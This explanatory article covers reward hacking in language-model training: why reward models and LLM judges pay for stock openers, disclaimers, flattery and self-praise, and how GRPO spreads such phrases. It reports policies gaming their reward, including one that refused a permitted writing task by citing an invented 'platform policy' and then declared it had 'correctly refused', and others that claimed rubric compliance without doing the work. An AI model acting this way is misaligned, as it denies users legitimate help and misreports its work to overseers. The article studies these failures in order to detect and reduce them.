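# How language models learn to raise their reward with preambles, disclaimers and praise of themselves

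## What are reward-inflating preambles and self-descriptions?

Developers of chat assistants usually finish a language model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scorer grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For open-ended questions, the scorer is often a trained model too, and some of its errors are systematic, so certain wording raises the score even when the answer is no better. For example, a response might open with a cheerful stock sentence, add an unnecessary warning, present its writer as a physician, or end by claiming to meet every requirement.

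A reward-raising phrase at the start of a response is called a preamble, or opener. Text that describes the response itself as correct, complete or good is a self-assessment, wherever it appears. Over many rounds of training, a model can learn to add such phrases to nearly everything it writes, and in the worst cases the phrase replaces the answer.

### The training loop

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. In the training loop described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, each round starts with a batch of prompts from a dataset. The policy writes one or more responses to each prompt, picking each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. The scorer gives every finished response a number. The optimiser then changes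 the policy's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable and those of low-scoring responses less probable. GRPO, a common version of this procedure, scores several responses to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average.

The score normally covers the response as a whole. A mark of 7.4 gives the optimiser no information about which sentence earned it.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three fairly small policies on about 117,000 prompts, with eight responses to each prompt. A run of 1,200 updates took around 120 hours.

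### Where the score comes from

In arithmetic or programming, a fixed rule can score a response by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. No such rule exists for a letter of condolence or a question about a sore neck, so developers use a learned reward, which is a score from a trained model.

One source of such scores is a reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that gives a response a single number. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person (or another model) has marked one as better. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the usual training loss:

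$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the preferred response, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. If both responses get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

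An LLM judge is a language model that grades responses in words, scores or yes/no verdicts. Liu and colleagues used judges that scored responses from 0 to 9, under written rules about following instructions precisely and being helpful, accurate and harmless. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If a judge gives a 60 percent probability to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the reward is 7.4, so wording that shifts those probabilities even slightly changes the reward. Other judges compare two responses and name a winner. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. The prompt has instructions for the judge to ignore the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants.

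A judge can also work from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that it checks one by one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a study of rubric-based training, reprints some criteria for a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone. The question comes from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with rubrics. A response gains 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 if it leaves out advice to see a professional should certain symptoms, such as tingling or numbness, appear or get worse. The final score is the total divided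 by the sum of the positive weights.

Rubrics are now used well beyond research prototypes. Shan and Shao list Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose technical reports indicate rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though the documentation is often incomplete.

### What the optimiser maximises

Whatever the source of the reward, the standard objective has the same form:

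$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes to the prompts $x$. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. For each response the policy writes, we divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the reference model gives it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours text that the reference model would seldom produce.

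The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point, even where moving away would increase its reward. According to Lambert, most implementations of training from human feedback include the penalty as of 2026, though Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero by default because the penalty had not improved their results. The penalty for adopting a given phrase depends on how likely the reference model already was to write it.

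### Reward hacking

This objective measures quality only through $r$, a learned proxy that can differ from true quality. Reward hacking means raising $r$ while true quality stays flat or falls.

Liu and colleagues showed the gap between reward and quality by grading the same policies with two kinds of judge. Small judges supplied the reward, and the larger model whose marks they had been trained on, gpt-oss-120b, served as the standard of quality. When the small judges gave marks without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the top mark of 9 in training, while the larger model's marks rose for a time and then dropped.

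Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether it includes cases where the reward rises but quality stays the same. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a formal definition by Joar Skalse and colleagues under which optimising the stand-in reward must strictly lower the expected true reward. That would exclude the plainest example of a reward-raising phrase, an empty compliment placed before a good answer, because the compliment doesn't change the answer's quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising score with falling quality as its working signal, but adds that an exploit can also leave quality unchanged.

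Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, include the flat case in their mathematics. They write the judge's score $J$ as a sum:

$$J = r_{\mathrm{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

$B$ is the part of the score that comes from the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random error. Reward hacking is a stretch of training in which the average of $B$ rises but the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ does not. A reward-raising phrase adds to $B$ but not to $r_{\mathrm{true}}$.

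### Uplift

To measure what a phrase earns, score a response, add the phrase, leave every other word alone, and score it again. The uplift is the difference:

$$\text{uplift} = r(x,\ \text{phrase} + y) - r(x,\ y)$$

Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale. The two responses below are invented, and so are their rewards.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| As a loaf ages, its starch slowly crystallises and the crumb turns firm. Freezing slows this down, and a refrigerator speeds it up. | 1.3 |
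| Great question, and here is a complete and accurate answer! As a loaf ages, its starch slowly crystallises and the crumb turns firm. Freezing slows this down, and a refrigerator speeds it up. | 2.1 |

The uplift is 0.8. The function $\sigma$ from the reward model's loss converts this lead into a 69 percent probability that a person would prefer the second response, even though it adds no facts to the first.

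The subtraction is the same for a phrase at the end of a response, except that the phrase comes after $y$. One subtraction is weak evidence because the uplift can vary from prompt to prompt. LLM judges also add noise. The judges used by Liu and colleagues sampled their output at random, so they could give the same text different marks. An average over many prompts and repeated gradings is more informative.

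He and colleagues use a stricter version of the test. They start with two responses to the same prompt and a guess about which behaviour explains the gap in reward. They then add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible, and rescore both with the same reward model. The guess passes only if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Across three reward models, guesses from the language model GPT-4o passed only 35 to 38 percent of the time. The guesses covered many kinds of behaviour, not just stock phrases, but the result is a good reason not to infer from reading alone that a phrase earns reward.

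*DynaCF* (2026) neutralises tone, verbosity or template-like expressions in the preferred response, keeps the content, and measures how much that response's lead over the rejected one changes. The rejected response stays the same, so its score cancels out, and the change in the lead shows how much the original wording raised the preferred response's score.

### Four kinds of phrase

A stock opener is a greeting, a compliment or an announcement that help is coming, such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!" Lambert lists "Certainly!" among the common signs of over-optimisation in early chat models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models can give higher scores to responses with exclamation marks, as in "Sure!"

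Self-assessments describe the response without adding to it. In *OPD Before RL*, one policy described a physics derivation without supplying it and finished with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave the response full marks. Shan and Shao's example is "I have ensured safety", which repeats a keyword from the rubric without doing the work that keyword refers to.

Disclaimers, such as "This is not medical advice", and refusals, such as "I cannot help with that", limit what the response offers.

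A claim of identity or authority is a statement of who is speaking or under whose rules, such as "As a cardiologist with twenty years of practice". Liu and colleagues recorded a case in which a prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The trained model declined, citing a "platform policy" that it had made up, and then added a note that the response had "correctly refused the task". The output contains a refusal, a claim of authority and a self-assessment.

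These kinds overlap. For example, "As an AI language model", which is also on Lambert's list, opens a response, claims an identity, and usually leads into a disclaimer.

### When a phrase is not a hack

A phrase with a positive uplift is not necessarily a hack. Under the three neck-pain criteria above alone, a response that covers posture and texting but omits the advice about worsening symptoms scores (9 + 6 − 5) / 15, or 0.67. Adding that advice raises the score to 1. The uplift of 0.33 is deserved, because someone whose hand starts to go numb should know to see a doctor. The same advice would help nobody after an explanation of stale bread. Similarly, a refusal is the right response to some requests. Whether a phrase is a hack therefore depends on the prompt as well as the wording, and calling it one requires evidence that it raised the reward without improving the response.

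Quality is harder to assess because nobody can observe it directly. One substitute is to grade responses again under stricter instructions. In *OPD Before RL*, a keyword search late in training flagged 75.2 percent of one policy's responses for language such as rubric references and claims of correctness. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with an instruction to give no credit for claims alone, the policy's overall score fell by about half, from 0.830 to 0.404.

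Wang, Hao and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the bias themselves. They add a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever a chosen feature, such as self-praise, appears, and they record the score without the bonus separately. They therefore know the exact gap between the two scores, though the unmodified score is still only the judge's estimate of quality.

Scoring the responses with a different judge may not expose the trick. The refusals with the made-up policy also scored highly with gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had chosen as their standard of quality. They found the trick by reading the responses.

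Longer answers need separate treatment because the extra length can bring content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* notes that reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are, and Shan and Shao class verbosity as a different exploit from parroting the rubric. But in the longer responses that *OPD Before RL* inspected, the extra text consisted of intermediate derivations, explicit assumptions and checks of units or final expressions. Removing a derivation would deprive the reader of useful content, unlike removing "Great question!" Adding a phrase also makes a response longer, so some of the increase in reward may come from length alone. A fairer comparison would replace the phrase with a neutral sentence of the same length.

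## Why does a learned reward pay for words that add nothing?

A reward model learns from records of which of two responses an annotator chose, not from a direct measure of helpfulness. Any wording that helps predict the choice can therefore raise the score, even if the annotator paid no attention to it. Other biases come from the language model used to build the reward model. Both kinds of bias exist before reinforcement learning starts.

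### Wording that accompanies good answers

The reward model's loss, $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-})\big)$, comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores. Minimising this loss makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In an invented dataset of 100 pairs, "Great question!" opens 70 of the preferred responses and 40 of the rejected ones. If its presence in one response is independent of its presence in the other, the pairs divide as follows.

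| Opener in preferred response | Opener in rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 28 |
| yes | no | 42 |
| no | yes | 12 |
| no | no | 18 |

Now reduce the reward model to a single number $w$, which it adds to the score of any response with the opener. In 46 of the pairs, both responses have the opener or both lack it, so $w$ cancels out. The other 54 pairs determine its value:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -42 \log \sigma(w) - 12 \log \sigma(-w) + \text{constant}$$

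The loss is lowest where $\sigma(w) = 42/54$, which gives $w = \log(42/12)$, or about 1.25. A response that starts with "Great question!" therefore scores 1.25 points higher than an otherwise identical response without it, and the model predicts that it will be preferred with 78 percent probability.

The weight also depends on how the responses are paired. With the same totals of 70 and 40, if the overlap is as small as possible, 60 pairs favour the opener and 30 count against it, and $w$ falls to 0.69. If the overlap is as large as possible, no pair counts against the opener, and $w$ keeps growing as long as training continues.

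This calculation doesn't require annotators to like the opener. Perhaps two models wrote the responses, and the more accurate one happened to begin with "Great question!" Because a reward model measures accuracy imperfectly, the opener remains useful evidence of which response is more accurate. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its own data, that a model can learn a feature even if that feature doesn't cause people's choices.

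Real preference data contain such imbalances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection used to train many open reward models. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. In the one-number model above, those rates would produce weights of 0.64 and 0.18.

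A reward model can also apply an association to prompts where it makes no sense. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, a response's predicted chance of winning fell by 34 percentage points if it emphasised environmental sustainability. The examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still apply the penalty where sustainability matters. It could likewise learn to reward warnings in answers about medicines, where they belong, and then reward them in an answer about bread.

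### What annotators like

Some wording wins because people prefer it. Movva and colleagues looked for such tastes in seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They represented the difference between the two responses in each pair as a list of numbers, then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to reduce each list to about four active features out of a possible 32. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated its effect on the chance of winning, with length held constant. In predicting people's choices, the features achieved about two thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance. The researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so that figure covers only subjective prompts.

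In HH-RLHF, an early dataset of conversations with an assistant, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' responses, headings, lists and bold type raised that chance by 19 points, and refusals lowered it by 31. Many of those refusals were correct, but voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe alternative.

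These tastes conflict between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several datasets, so the proportions can affect which style earns reward.

Separately trained reward models can also share a bias. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven of them to score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched overall depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The study did not examine phrasing.

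Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' preferences with people's using pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. Because the model had rewritten both versions in the pair, any other changes it tends to make should largely cancel out. The study used 100 queries for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Three people judged each pair, and the study took their majority vote as the human preference.

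Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. The models chose the list version 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed on only about 15 percent of those pairs. They disagreed on more than 50 percent of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

The study's example of a sycophantic rewrite begins, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose sycophantic versions roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose them about half the time. The four reward models chose them slightly less often than people did. A flattering opener may therefore earn much more reward from an LLM judge than from a reward model.

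Reward models differ from people partly because a reward model's scores are fixed and it always prefers the response with the higher score, however small the difference. People with a slight taste for jargon might choose the response with more of it 54 percent of the time. A reward model with a weight of 0.18 on jargon prefers that response every time if everything else is equal. A weak tendency in the data therefore becomes a consistent preference when two responses are otherwise close.

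Bharadwaj and colleagues then tested whether changing the training data would change the biases. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, which is good evidence that the data help to cause these biases. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did and the new pairs widened that gap.

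### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, so it begins with everything that model learned from its original training text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured what remains of this after reward training. They asked a question that calls for a one-word answer and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as that answer. Because every token is scored, the search is certain to find the highest-scoring one.

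In earlier work, the group had reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom", though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The 2026 study searched the same ten leading reward models as the earlier work, but with 54 questions instead of 3. It used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two dimensions of value, agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, friendship, family). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

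The pretrained models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. In a further test with models built on Alibaba's Qwen, that amount did not close the gap with either the Llama or the Gemma models.

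The Bradley–Terry loss may explain why an initial bias can last. Training corrects a score only when it contributes to a wrong or uncertain prediction about a pair in the data. If the pairs seldom compare two wordings, training does little to change their relative scores. This is only a plausible account, since Christian and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. They also tested words about values, not stock openers, so their results don't establish that a reward model favors "Certainly!" because of pretraining.

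### A liking for familiar styles

Language models have recognisable styles, and a reward model can respond to the style as well as the content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for this. They measured how typical a response $y$ is of a language model $m$ by comparing the probability that $m$ gives it with the probabilities from other models:

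$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

Here $s$ is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. The subtraction corrects for bland responses, which are probable under every model. A high $\Delta s_m$ means the response is especially probable under $m$.

The test used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. The reward correlated with this measure for every reward model, but the average correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to around 1 percent of the variation in reward ranks. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16 percent of the variation.

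A reward model's preference for its own family is at most part of the explanation, because some of these correlations were positive and others negative. Saumya Malik and colleagues had earlier found more direct evidence of this preference: reward models rank responses from their own lineage slightly higher on average. Fein and colleagues warn that a policy could receive inflated rewards if its reward model favours the style of its own family. Stock openings are part of a model's style, but a measure over the whole response can't show how much they contribute.

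### Hedges, and which biases a simple correction removes

Fein and colleagues also compared the opener "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", keeping the question and answer the same. When the correct answer carried the hedge, the reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6 percent. When the answer was wrong, all five models scored the confident version higher. The hedge thus has a negative uplift, and a policy could gain reward by sounding certain whether or not it was right. This fits the preference against uncertainty that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

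The researchers then tried to remove the bias without retraining. Just before the output layer, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, $h$. They averaged $h$ over hedged answers and over plain ones, and scaled the difference to unit length to get a direction, $p$. They then subtracted the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top} h)\, p$$

After this correction, the models penalised hedges less. They still preferred direct answers to questions they could answer correctly, but now preferred hedged answers to questions they had got wrong. The same method reduced biases about length and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent at worst.

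The length results also show that correcting one bias can create another. The oldest of the five models rewarded padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to discourage padding, sometimes scored a short wrong answer higher than a long correct one.

Agreement with the user proved harder to remove. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer, the models scored the wrong answer higher in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The correction couldn't reduce this error without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues expect the same difficulty with model style, because its signals are mixed up with the content of the response.

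A fixed opener is more like the hedge than like sycophancy, because its wording doesn't change with the question. It should therefore be one of the easier biases to remove, if someone has already identified the phrase.

### Courtesies among a reward model's features

Researchers can also examine a reward model's internal features to find what raises its score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a model whose reward is a sum over features, $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$, where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ responds to the text and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. They trained it on Skywork preference data and had GPT-4o label the features from passages that activated them.

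Several features with positive weights activate on polite closings. One labelled "ethical considerations" activates on the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, "guidance and support", activates on a message ending in "Take care!", and "general advice" activates on a book recommendation that ends with "Happy reading!" The "ethical considerations" feature has a weight of 0.00071, nearly as large as the 0.00080 for a feature for calculations and programming.

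Zhang and colleagues present these features as evidence that the model has learned human preferences. The examples also support a less favourable reading, in which some of the reward goes to stock courtesies that the features' labels describe as something better. They don't settle the matter, because the same features respond to useful sentences, such as advice never to request sensitive information by email, and a feature's weight has little effect when the feature is barely active. This reward model also reads its features at the last token of the response, so a closing phrase is especially well placed to influence them. The study didn't measure how much the reward rises when the closings are added to otherwise identical responses.

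Other studies choose features using more controlled comparisons. *SAFER* (2025) compares activity on preferred and rejected responses to find features related to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs that differ in surface format or style and suppresses the features that respond to format. Its design could be adapted to courtesies by pairing each response with a copy that lacks the closing phrase.

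### What tests on fixed text cannot show

All these tests score existing text, so they can show that a bias is present but not that a policy will learn to exploit it. A phrase that greatly raises the reward does no harm in training if the policy never writes it. Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether policies pick up the biases during training, and they note that the starting policy, the training algorithm and the sampling method may also matter.

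A policy may also find a phrase that no researcher thought to test. The exhaustive search works for single tokens because the vocabulary is small enough to score, but the roughly 85,500 tokens that Llama and Gemma share make more than seven billion two-token openers. For longer phrases, Christian and colleagues point to search methods that find high-scoring text but can't guarantee that it is the best.

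Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt and used the reward model to pick one, which was the closest they came to training. On held-out chat prompts, the correlation between length and reward within a prompt had an average strength of 0.10, which their correction reduced to 0.04. But picking responses this way doesn't change the policy's weights, so a phrase that helps a response get picked is no more likely to appear in the next batch.

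## How does training find such a phrase and spread it?

A phrase must first appear by chance in a scored response. After that, its spread depends on how the training method turns scores into changes to the policy.

### One response in eight

Take GRPO, with eight responses to the question about stale bread. Seven are plain and score 5. The eighth is about as good, but it happens to open with "Great question!" and scores 6. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which measures how far its score lies above or below the group's average:

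$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

The average $\bar{r}$ is 5.125 and the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is 0.331. The response with the opener gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65. Each of the others gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different standard deviation, which would give 2.47 and −0.35.

Leaving aside refinements such as clipping, the optimiser then moves the policy's weights in the direction

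$$g = \sum_i A_i \, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same 2.65 multiplies each one. The tokens in "Great question!" therefore get the same credit as those in the sentence about starch.

Repetition eventually separates the opener from the content. The next response with the same opener may be about tax forms or Roman roads, and its content will share little with an answer about bread. Training therefore pushes the content in many directions, while its pushes on the opener add up, which favours phrases that fit any prompt.

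### From accident to habit

If the opener is the only thing that separates the scores, the advantages depend only on how many of the eight responses have it.

| Responses with the opener | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

As the opener spreads, each response that uses it gets a smaller advantage, and the penalty for leaving it out grows. When seven of the eight responses have it, the one without it gets an advantage of −2.65. When all eight have it, every advantage is zero, so the scores don't push the policy to drop it.

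At first, the main obstacle is that the opener is rare. If the policy writes it in one response out of a thousand, fewer than 1 percent of groups contain it, and the other groups provide no information about its uplift. At one in a hundred, about 8 percent of groups contain it, and at one in ten, 57 percent do. The opener should therefore spread slowly, then quickly, then level off.

Li and colleagues derived the same fall in advantage for programming tasks, where the reward comes from a weak test that a response can pass by cheating. They used this result to decide which answers to check for cheating. They ran a stricter test on about a third of the passing answers and penalised any cheats it caught. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs when they checked the groups with the fewest passing answers first. When they checked groups in random order, 36 to 52 percent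 of responses still cheated late in training.

### Small uplifts and noisy scores

If the opener adds only 0.1, the eighth response scores 5.1. The average is 5.0125, the standard deviation is 0.0331, and the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38. The size of the increase doesn't affect them because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on which response scores higher.

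Real scores also vary for other reasons. Suppose differences in quality and random errors by the judge give the eight scores a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An uplift of 0.1 then gives the opener an average advantage of only about 0.09, while its advantage in any single group typically varies by about 1 in either direction. The opener would have to appear roughly 500 times before its average advantage was two standard errors above zero. Training can still favor an opener with a small uplift, because random errors average out over many appearances and leave the judge's bias, but this takes many more appearances than it would with a large uplift.

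The same division can also magnify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that it gives every prompt the same total weight, even when the responses hardly differ in quality and most of the variation in reward is error. In a run with a reward model, removing the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. It made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmark, so some of that gain could reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

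*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generators, calls the problem "illusory advantage". Its reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images, and the normalisation turned these tiny differences into large advantages, which led to reward hacking. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar case in language model agents. When every attempt at a task fails, a tiny extra reward may be the only difference within the group, and GRPO turns it into a large advantage. Training could reinforce a stock opener in the same way on easy questions, where all eight answers are equally good.

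### Planting a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues planted bonuses to separate bias from quality, and their experiments also show how long a policy takes to find a bias. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge gave a clean score from 0 to 1, and a second judge decided which responses earned a bonus of 0.5. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with constraints to satisfy.

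The experiments rewarded four features: particular words, a particular structure, blessing phrases and self-praise. The rewarded words were ones related to "empower" on VerInstruct and closings like "feel free" on HealthBench. There were eight runs, one for each feature on each dataset.

The researchers defined the onset as the first step at which two smoothed measures both passed a threshold. These were the average gap between the boosted and clean scores and the share of top-scoring responses that had the feature. The researchers tried twelve pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15 to 30 percent, and took the step that came up most often.

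Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The last column below gives each trained policy's score on a test that matches its training data (IFBench for policies trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench for those trained on HealthBench).

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
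| VerInstruct | words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bonus for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for structure on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these features too rarely to learn to exploit the bonus before training ended. This is plausible because features that rarely appear are rarely rewarded, but they didn't extend the runs to check.

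### What predicts the onset

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature accompanies good answers. The researchers computed it from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1 / (1 - p_1)}{p_0 / (1 - p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of successful responses with the feature, and $p_0$ is the share of unsuccessful responses with it. If 20 percent of successful responses and 10 percent of unsuccessful ones had the feature, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio would be 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

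Within each dataset, features with lower odds ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers gets extra reinforcement from the clean score. Self-praise had the lowest ratio in both datasets, so the clean score may have worked against it for hundreds of steps.

This pattern comes from only six runs, though, and the study's follow-up weakens it. The researchers repeated two of the runs, structure on VerInstruct and words on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both new sizes, structure had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87) but a far later onset, although the researchers report that the relationship held at every bonus size. With ratios from only the first 30 steps, the order contradicts the pattern at all three sizes. The two runs used different datasets, so the pattern may still hold within each one. How often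 the policy writes a feature at the start of training could matter just as much as the odds ratio.

The onset came earlier with a larger bonus. For words on HealthBench, it was at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. For structure on VerInstruct, it moved only from step 316 to 301 to 262. The size of the bonus mattered because the clean scores varied within each group, and a larger bonus was easier to distinguish from that variation. If the clean scores within each group had been identical, the size would have made no difference.

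Once a feature had caught on, its spread depended more on how easy it was to write. With the standard bonus, the "feel free" closings went from 20 to 60 percent prevalence in 18 steps, while the structural feature took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the bonus. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in 66 percent of attempts for the structural feature and 95 to 100 percent for the others. A stock opener is more like the "feel free" closings than the structural feature, so it should spread quickly once the policy has found it.

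### What the habit costs

Training with the clean judge alone raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.7 to 33.3 on IFBench and from 42.8 to 47.4 on HealthBench. All three hacked VerInstruct runs scored lower than the model had before training. On HealthBench, the policies rewarded for words and blessing phrases kept part of the gain, but the self-praising policy fell to 36.1. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. It also appears in training runs where nobody has added a bonus for it.

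Skill can suffer because the bonus changes which responses count as good. A response that has the feature and a clean score of 0.4 gets 0.9 in total, so it beats a response without the feature that scores 0.8. GRPO then makes everything in the worse response more likely.

A general benchmark can fail to show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares responses, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored higher than the cleanly trained one, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge favored the hacked style.

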